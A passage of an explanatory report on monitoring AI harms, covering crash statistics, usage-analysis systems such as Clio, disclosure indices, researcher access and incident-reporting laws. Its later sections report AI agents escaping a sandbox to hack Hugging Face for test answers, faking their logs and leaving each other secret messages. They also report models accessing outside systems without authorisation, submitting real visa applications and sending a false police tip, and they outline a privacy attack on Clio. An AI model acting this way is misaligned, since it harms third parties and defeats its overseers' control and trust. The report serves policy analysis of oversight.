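Chance affects any count of rare events. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a count of 64, the standard deviation is about 8. An exact 95% confidence interval for the expected number of crashes runs from 49.3 to 81.7, which gives a rate between 0.99 and 1.63 per million miles.

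Since 1.28 is 68% below the human rate, the human rate must be about 4.0. The interval therefore puts Waymo's rate between 59% and 75% below that of human drivers. The human figure adds almost no random error, because 222 billion miles at that rate would include nearly 900,000 crash involvements.

The interval doesn't cover mistakes in judgement or in the mileage. But Waymo would have needed about 200 police-reportable crashes to match the human rate, which would mean the researchers overlooked two-thirds of them. If the true mileage was 45 million instead of 50 million, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than the human rate. Human drivers also fail to report many reportable crashes, which makes their rate look lower than it is.

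The average combines very different results from different cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The results also apply only to Waymo. Cruise, another robotaxi company, had 50 police-reportable crashes, but without its driverless mileage nobody can tell whether it was safer.

#### Types of crash

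Waymo's advantage depended on the kind of crash. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars were 91% less likely per mile than human drivers to rear-end another vehicle, but only 40% less likely to be rear-ended, which depends more on the other car's driver.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles. The method comes from company research, including the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The table shows the number of crashes with a reported injury and the number expected of human drivers over the same distance.

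| Crash type | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| All types, including others | About 1,023 | About 182 |

Rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but 17% of human drivers', even though Waymo had about half as many rear-end crashes as expected. Their share is higher because other kinds of crashes fell further. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares such shares across all the companies that report to NHTSA. This method doesn't need mileage data, but without it the comparison can't show whether any company's cars are safer than human drivers.

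Waymo's human baseline comes from police records in the same counties, weighted toward the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The baseline includes drunk and tired drivers, so it reflects the surrounding traffic rather than how well an alert, sober person could drive. The comparison does not adjust for time of day.

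IIHS found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%, but its study does not fully verify Waymo's figures because both analyses use crash reports and mileage from Waymo. Waymo also lists IIHS as a research partner. Anyone can download the mileage and the crash reports' identifying numbers and repeat the calculation, but checking the mileage itself would require the cars' logs or another record of their trips. For serious crashes, police reports provide a partial check independent of Waymo.

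In an April letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to make every company report its monthly mileage by location. It also asked for one clean record per crash and an end to redacting whole narratives. Teoh and colleagues had judged each crash by reading its narrative, a method they say won't be practical as fleets grow. NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reports of automated-driving crashes a year. In May, NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form.

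### What medicine and driving have that chatbots lack

Medicine and driving both had data on exposure and outcomes before AI arrived. Hospitals keep records of scans and diagnoses for treatment and billing, and governments have long collected crash reports and estimated traffic. Researchers can therefore compare AI with an existing standard, though the comparison is weaker where a company doesn't publish its mileage or a hospital doesn't share its results.

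| | Radiology AI | Driverless cars | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Scans that the tool has read | Miles without a human driver | Conversations in which a particular harm could occur |
| Evidence of the outcome | Radiologist's report, later scans, tissue tests | Damage, injuries, police reports | Often none that anyone has linked to the conversation |
| Delay | From the same day to years | Usually none, though injuries may emerge later | From minutes to years |
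| Who holds the raw data | Hospitals and vendors | The operating company | The AI company has the conversation, others may have the outcome |

A crash is usually obvious at once, but some medical outcomes take years to appear. Suppose an AI tool checks patients for early lung cancer, and doctors need a year of follow-up to learn whether a patient who seemed healthy had it. The vendor may replace the model during that year, and the hospital would then be measuring the accuracy of a model it no longer uses.

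Some outcomes never enter the record because the AI's answer determines who gets checked. If a cancer screening tool flags 100 of 10,000 patients and biopsies find cancer in 40 of them, the hospital knows how many alarms were correct but not how many cancers the tool missed among the 9,900 people it cleared. The tool found about 80% of all cases if 0.1% of the cleared patients have cancer, but only about 45% if 0.5% do. Following up a random sample of the cleared patients would narrow this range, though the sample would have to be large because cancer is rare among them.

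General-purpose chatbots have both problems and several others. One product may answer questions about medicines, tax and divorce, and each kind of advice needs its own measure of success. Conversations also vary much more than miles do, from jokes to medical emergencies. The human baseline is unclear too, since the user might otherwise have asked a doctor, searched the web or done nothing. Narrower tools come closer to meeting the conditions for a registry. For example, a reviewer can check an AI scribe's notes against a recording of the appointment.

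The pharmacy chatbot falls in between. The pharmacy has the conversations and knows who takes warfarin, but hospitals have the records of bleeding. With patients' consent, a registry could link the two. Suppose 40,000 patients each ask the chatbot about painkillers once, and 2% of them, or 800, would go to hospital with bleeding over the next few months whatever it said. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice to 400 of the 40,000 and doubles their risk, that adds 8 cases. Chance would commonly move the total by 28 in either direction, so nobody would notice the increase.

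If reviewers first identified the 400 bad answers, they could compare the patients who received them with similar patients who got good advice. They would expect 8 cases of bleeding in the first group and find about 16, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The registry would need the conversations and the hospital records, and the company and the hospitals would have to agree to share them.

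## Company usage data and outside access to it

The company that runs a chatbot has much of the exposure data that outside monitors lack. It can count users and conversations, see which messages set off its safety filters, and check an account's history to see whether a dangerous answer was a one-off. If the pharmacy wanted to know how many people on blood thinners had asked its chatbot about painkillers, it could search its own logs, while the consumer group could only estimate the number or ask for it.

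Operators also lack some data about how their systems are used. Some business customers have contracts under which the AI company keeps no record of their conversations. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that when a developer releases a model's parameters for anyone to run, it can't observe what goes wrong on other people's computers. Logs also end with the conversation, so they won't show whether a user with back pain later took ibuprofen.

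### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. The instructions tell it to leave out private details.
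2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into groups.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of answers from each remaining group, plus some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short description.
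5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

Claude also arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones. The k-means step looks for the grouping that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers for conversation $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the average of the group it belongs to.

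Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group description contained private data. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic published the instructions it gives the models, so outsiders can check the method by trying them on public conversations. But they can't check the results, such as Tamkin and colleagues' report that web and mobile app development made up over 10% of a million Claude conversations, because nobody outside Anthropic can draw that sample again.

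Clio is also poorly suited to detecting rare harms. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 will contain two or three cases. With a minimum group size of 50, a pattern must appear in at least one conversation in 5,000 to get its own group. The dangerous answers would probably end up in a large group with a general title such as "advice on pain relief".

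Anthropic's safety staff use a less restricted version of the company's usage-analysis tool. It skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results to individual accounts. They have used it to find networks of automated accounts producing spam and accounts reselling access to Claude. They also compared its findings with their safety filters and found that the filters were flagging harmless statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters and missing translations of sexually explicit text. Outsiders who see only the published summaries can't check a company's filters this way.

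### Outside studies of Claude conversations

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot in which Anthropic let three outside groups use its system for analyzing conversations for their own research. Groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations with the Claude chatbot, and METR studied about 250,000 with Claude Code, a programming agent. The researchers chose the questions, and Anthropic ran the analysis. The researchers received percentages and descriptions of groups of conversations, but not the conversations themselves.

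The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The finding depends on Claude's judgement of what counts as consequential, which the researchers could not check against the conversations.

They could practise on WildChat, a public dataset whose original conversations they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's real traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading groups on the real traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains one cause. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and has no "nothing" option, it will find a fault in every one. Anthropic also removed all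 results for one question from the Oxford data because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

The contracts limited Anthropic's review to privacy, confidential information, details that could help people break its rules, and research accuracy. The partners may publish unflattering findings. But Anthropic picked partners it already knew, paid for the runs and inspected every description before sharing it. It redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly where a description showed how users had got around its safeguards. Anthropic has published what the researchers received, so others can check the researchers' interpretation of the results, but they can't check the sample or the sorting.

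The sample leaves out business customers and anyone who reaches Claude through the API, so the pharmacy chatbot's conversations would not be in it.

#### How private are the summaries?

Wider access increases the privacy risk. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew a target's age, sex and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to make the system reveal the target's medical history. This worked in up to 65% of cases, and the extracted answers were almost always right.

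Anthropic commissioned its own test, in which a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot's results and failed. The two findings are compatible because the Imperial team used only published material and planted no conversations. Anthropic considers planting impractical, since an attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or questions in advance and the planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, could know the dates and questions. This seems a fair objection to opening the programme to many more groups, though nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system.

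Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. That should protect users better, but it will also hide more of the uncommon harms that monitors want to find.

### OpenAI's usage study

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, applied a similar approach to ChatGPT. OpenAI's economic research team wrote the paper with the Harvard economist David Deming. Automated tools sorted a sample of messages by topic and purpose, and no researcher read them. The sample was 1.5 million conversations according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, but about 1.1 million according to the HBS AI Institute, a Harvard Business School group to which Deming belongs.

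About 70% of use was unrelated to work. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, wanted a task done in 40%, and expressed themselves or played in 11%. The share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, counting only names the software could classify.

Company usage figures are useful as exposure data. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports about 2.5 billion messages a day and over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. If a monitor knew what share of messages concerned medicines, it could estimate how often a medical error might occur. But the study covers only consumer plans, and its categories are much broader than "painkillers for people on warfarin". Outside researchers can use surveys and browser panels to test the broad findings, such as the balance between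 work and leisure, but only OpenAI can rerun the classification on the original messages.

### OpenAI's figures on distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company wrote detailed definitions of each problem, had clinicians review them, and used them to measure real traffic. The last column of the table is based on 800 million weekly users, the total that the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* used to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

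| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row. The user percentage for suicide counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message percentage also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The annual total cannot be calculated from the weekly figures. It could range from 1.2 million people, if the same people came back every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each week.

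OpenAI warns that its detection produces false alarms, which can outnumber correct flags when the condition is rare. For example, if 0.05% of users showed suicidal intent, and the software caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.11% of everyone else, it would flag 0.15% of all users, and nearly three-quarters of those flags would be wrong. The announcement gives neither the false-alarm rate nor the share of real cases that the software misses, so the true number of users showing suicidal intent could be well above or below 1.2 million.

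OpenAI also estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before the update. At the mid-2025 volume, about 8.75 million messages a week would show signs of suicidal thinking. The update would leave about 306,000 inadequate responses a week if the earlier rate was 10%, or about 31,000 if it was 1%.

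Outsiders can put their own difficult questions to the new model and judge its answers, but their judgements will differ. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of responses. Outside testing also can't measure how often real users received a bad answer.

### What companies disclose

Most companies publish less than Anthropic or OpenAI. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41 out of 100.

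Companies earned 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for impact, a category that covers who uses the model and in which products. For usage data, Anthropic earned 60%, OpenAI 20%, and Google, Meta and xAI 0%. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but 55 of the 100 questions were new and others had become stricter, so much of the fall may reflect a harder test. The Index also measures disclosure rather than knowledge, so on several questions a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it. IBM and Writer, two of the highest scorers, said they lacked information from the businesses using their models about the amount and purpose of that use. The researchers don't test whether a disclosed figure is correct.

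The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has tried to define what companies should document after release. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, set out four practices:

- sharing how people use a model, by region, industry and purpose
- supporting research on its effects on jobs, the environment and the spread of synthetic content
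- reporting safety incidents and breaches of the rules of use
- publishing summaries of user feedback and what the company did about it

Pratt and Tanjaya found that companies collect some usage data but generally don't share it. They cite privacy limits, which participants in NIST's workshops also raised, as well as restrictive contracts, trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits. Without agreed standards, each company can also claim that someone else is responsible. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that companies start by publishing totals they already have, which would avoid many of the privacy problems.

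### Estimating use from outside

When companies don't share their usage logs, researchers look for public evidence of use. The UK AI Security Institute did this for AI agents in *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Programmers publish MCP servers, small programs that give an agent tools for jobs such as reading a file or sending an email. The researchers gathered servers from public lists, classified about 177,000 tools by what they do, and used monthly download counts to estimate how much people used them.

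According to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on office computers, software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Tools that change something in the outside world, rather than only read information, rose from 27% to 65% of usage by February 2026. This supports the suspicion that much of the rise in the Loss of Control Observatory's count comes from more people running more powerful agents.

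Downloads are only a rough measure of use. An automated system may download the same server every time it rebuilds a program, while a bank may download one once and run it a million times. Public lists also omit companies' private tools and the results of agents' actions. But anyone can recount the downloads, whereas outsiders can't do the same with Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs.

### Access under European law

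All the access to logs described so far was voluntary. Several companies also offer researchers free or discounted use of their models, which lowers the cost of testing but doesn't give them access to the logs. Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 companies disclosed how outsiders could get API credits.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers who meet certain conditions a legal right to some internal company data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. A researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose how the research is funded, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The project must study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children. A national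 regulator vets the application and, if it approves, orders the company to provide the data. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025.

The Act has no separate category for chatbots. It applies to AI features inside designated services, such as the AI summaries in Google Search and Grok on X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok. A standalone assistant comes under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold, and the Commission began to assess it. That figure covers search, so it is unclear whether the Act would apply to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

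No one seems to have published a study based on chatbot logs obtained under Article 40. When Anthropic described its pilot in August 2026, it believed that outsiders had never before published independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Researchers have struggled even to use the Act's simpler right to access public data. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing such access, after reaching preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok that October. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but it must propose another way to provide the data.

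### When the supplied data is wrong

Access doesn't guarantee that the data is complete. From 2020 Facebook gave academics a large dataset on how users saw and shared web links. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that it didn't match a report Facebook had published on its most-viewed content. That September, the *New York Times* reported that the dataset had omitted about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leanings the company couldn't determine. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. By then researchers had spent many months working with the data.

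An omission like this can distort a result without leaving any sign in the dataset. Suppose a false story reached 4% of politically engaged users and 1% of everyone else, and the two groups were the same size. The story would have reached 2.5% of all users, but researchers with data on only the first group would report 4%. Facebook had also added random noise to protect privacy, so small discrepancies looked normal. Giglietto found the error only because he had a second set of figures to compare.

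AI usage data needs the same kind of comparison. Suppose 1,000 volunteers record their conversations with a chatbot for a month, 42,000 in all, and agree to let the company release its records for their accounts. If the company's file contains only 21,000 conversations, half are missing, and the volunteers can look for what the missing ones have in common. The volunteers don't need to be typical users for this check to work. It would work less well on Clio's summaries, which can't be traced to accounts and draw on a random sample.

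### Terms of service and account bans

Researchers who collect their own data may break a company's rules. Longpre and Appel warn that terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that these bans, read broadly, could cover an ordinary audit. The company can also close the researcher's account. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films.

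Privacy law can be a real obstacle to outside research, but companies can also use it as an excuse. In August 2021, a month before the dataset error became public, Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers were sending them copies of the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the commission replied that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

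Chat logs are more sensitive than advertisements, and EU law gives health information extra protection, but some outside access is still possible. In the copyright case news publishers brought against OpenAI, a US judge ordered the company, despite its privacy objections, to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers' lawyers must keep the conversations confidential, so the order doesn't help the public, but it shows that a court can find a workable compromise between privacy and access.

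#### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Longpre and Appel want companies to publish such rules and not take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke them. Without this promise, they argue, researchers will avoid certain tests or keep quiet about flaws they find, which the company then can't fix. Some of the same researchers had proposed in 2024 that companies also protect researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for researchers in advance and by giving suspended researchers a way to appeal.

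Companies have practical reasons to hesitate before allowing outside access. Bulk automated requests for dangerous material from an auditor are hard to tell apart from a criminal's, and a criminal can claim to be an auditor. Published methods for defeating safeguards may also help attackers, which is why Anthropic redacted some results from its pilot. Registering auditors in advance addresses the first concern fairly well, and delaying publication reduces the second. But registration can also weaken monitoring, because a company that knows which accounts belong to auditors could treat them better than ordinary users.

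Existing protections for researchers are incomplete. Many companies promise not to sue people who report security flaws, but Longpre and Appel note that the companies' reward programmes often exclude other faults, such as dangerous medical advice. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but this policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to support an exemption for research into AI bias and other harmful outputs, partly because account bans aren't a matter of copyright law.

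The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise no legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators they give access to, provided the evaluators respect users' data and follow the company's disclosure policy. By the time of the Transparency Index, seven of its 13 companies had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had not signed. The promise covers only the most capable models and evaluators the company has accepted, so the volunteers questioning the pharmacy's chatbot would still depend on the pharmacy's terms of service.

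## Incident reports required by law

Companies decide most of what outsiders learn from their usage data, but a government can order them to report when something goes wrong. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring such reports for AI. These laws cover a much narrower set of events than the US order on driverless-car crashes, and the public sees very little of what companies report under them.

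### Who must report, and what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, applies to companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these companies must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

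Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for hiring, to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early-warning system for harmful patterns. Companies have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, 10 if someone died, and two for the most severe or widespread events, according to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for software developers. Article 72 also requires these companies to collect data on how their systems perform after sale, but they keep those records themselves.

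Article 73 has probably not taken effect yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as its start date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mätzler's account of what began in August 2026 mentions general-purpose models, transparency and prohibited practices, but not high-risk systems.

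DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out the Act's definition of a serious incident. The AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Frontier developers are companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that both use essentially California's definition with a shorter deadline.

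| | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of the systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Events | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Essentially as in California |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most severe events | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
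| Recipient | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | National authority | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state agency |
| What the public sees | No routine publication | No routine publication | Anonymised annual totals from 2027 | Nothing before 2027 |
| Start | Enforceable since August 2026 | Probably postponed to 2027–28 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A California incident report must give the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Officials may share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it is exempt from the state's public-records law. A large developer that violates the frontier model law risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according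 to the law firm O'Melveny.

None of these laws would clearly produce a report about the man with the bleeding ulcer. Bad medical advice is not among SB 53's categories. The EU definition is wider, and his hospital stay might count as serious harm to health, but the AI company would first have to learn about it.

### How the Hugging Face breach became known

The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first major test of these rules. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. They found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test.

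Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only later, and said so on 21 July.

### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

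SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Legislators narrowed some of the categories to events that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would not qualify under a category that requires bodily injury.

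The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly. It arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception.

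In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigation, published in late August after Snow's testimony, found much stronger evidence of deception: the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The main remaining obstacle is the risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena had already thought the hardest condition to meet.

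A company may need a full investigation to decide whether its agents were deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe had grown. These findings are a poor condition for requiring a first report, because that report is meant to prompt the investigation.

### What the EU notification triggered

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the breach, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach fits the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report this breach, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

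The Act also exempts research, testing and development. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a lawyer, who called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes a test as one in service. It also reports a Commission official's reply that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

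So far, the only known result of the notification is more questions for OpenAI. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By mid-October, neither company had been publicly found to have broken the law. The notification did not trigger a compulsory outside investigation or a duty to share the lessons with other developers, because the EU rules provide for neither.

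OpenAI's handling of other incidents shows how much reporting depends on the company's own judgement. It filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, though *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds the event hard to fit into the legal definition. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

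The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, makes reporting a little easier by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". It also requires companies to consider near misses, which the Act never mentions, when they reassess their risks. Neither text helps outsiders judge whether a company reported "without undue delay". They would need to know when the report arrived, and the Commission would not say when it received the wiki report.

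### The US federal process

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report an escape like this one, and voluntary disclosure has been slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

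In October, Anthropic drew a federal response when it disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form during a test, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic itself reported the submissions to the government. Another of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic noticed only in late September.

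The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It held its first formal meeting on 15 October and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting system. But the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and the meeting discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies therefore face political pressure to report but no new legal duty.

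On 16 October three federal agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face breach would fit this definition without anyone having to show that it involved deception or catastrophe. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance also asks companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes, and it creates channels for reporting to the three agencies.

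In mid-November the task force changed its approach and urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the news page of the software company Emergent. Michael was still working out common reporting procedures with the companies. The task force's review reportedly covers incident reporting (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*), and its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. As of early December, federal reporting remains voluntary.

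### Two proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which the AI policy think tank published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

1. Make companies report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
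4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an action to a particular agent.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, so that companies report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The second would settle the dispute over testing. Under the fourth, Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents were attacking it. There is also a strong case for the third, because the only outside investigation took place on OpenAI's terms. It covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, so nobody outside the company has publicly answered those questions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed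 an independent agency to conduct such investigations.

In October, Matias and Zhang, writing for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, made a different criticism of New York's law. They argue that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to the risk from an agent, and would look instead at how independently the agent acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The model's developer would probably not see such an attack, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

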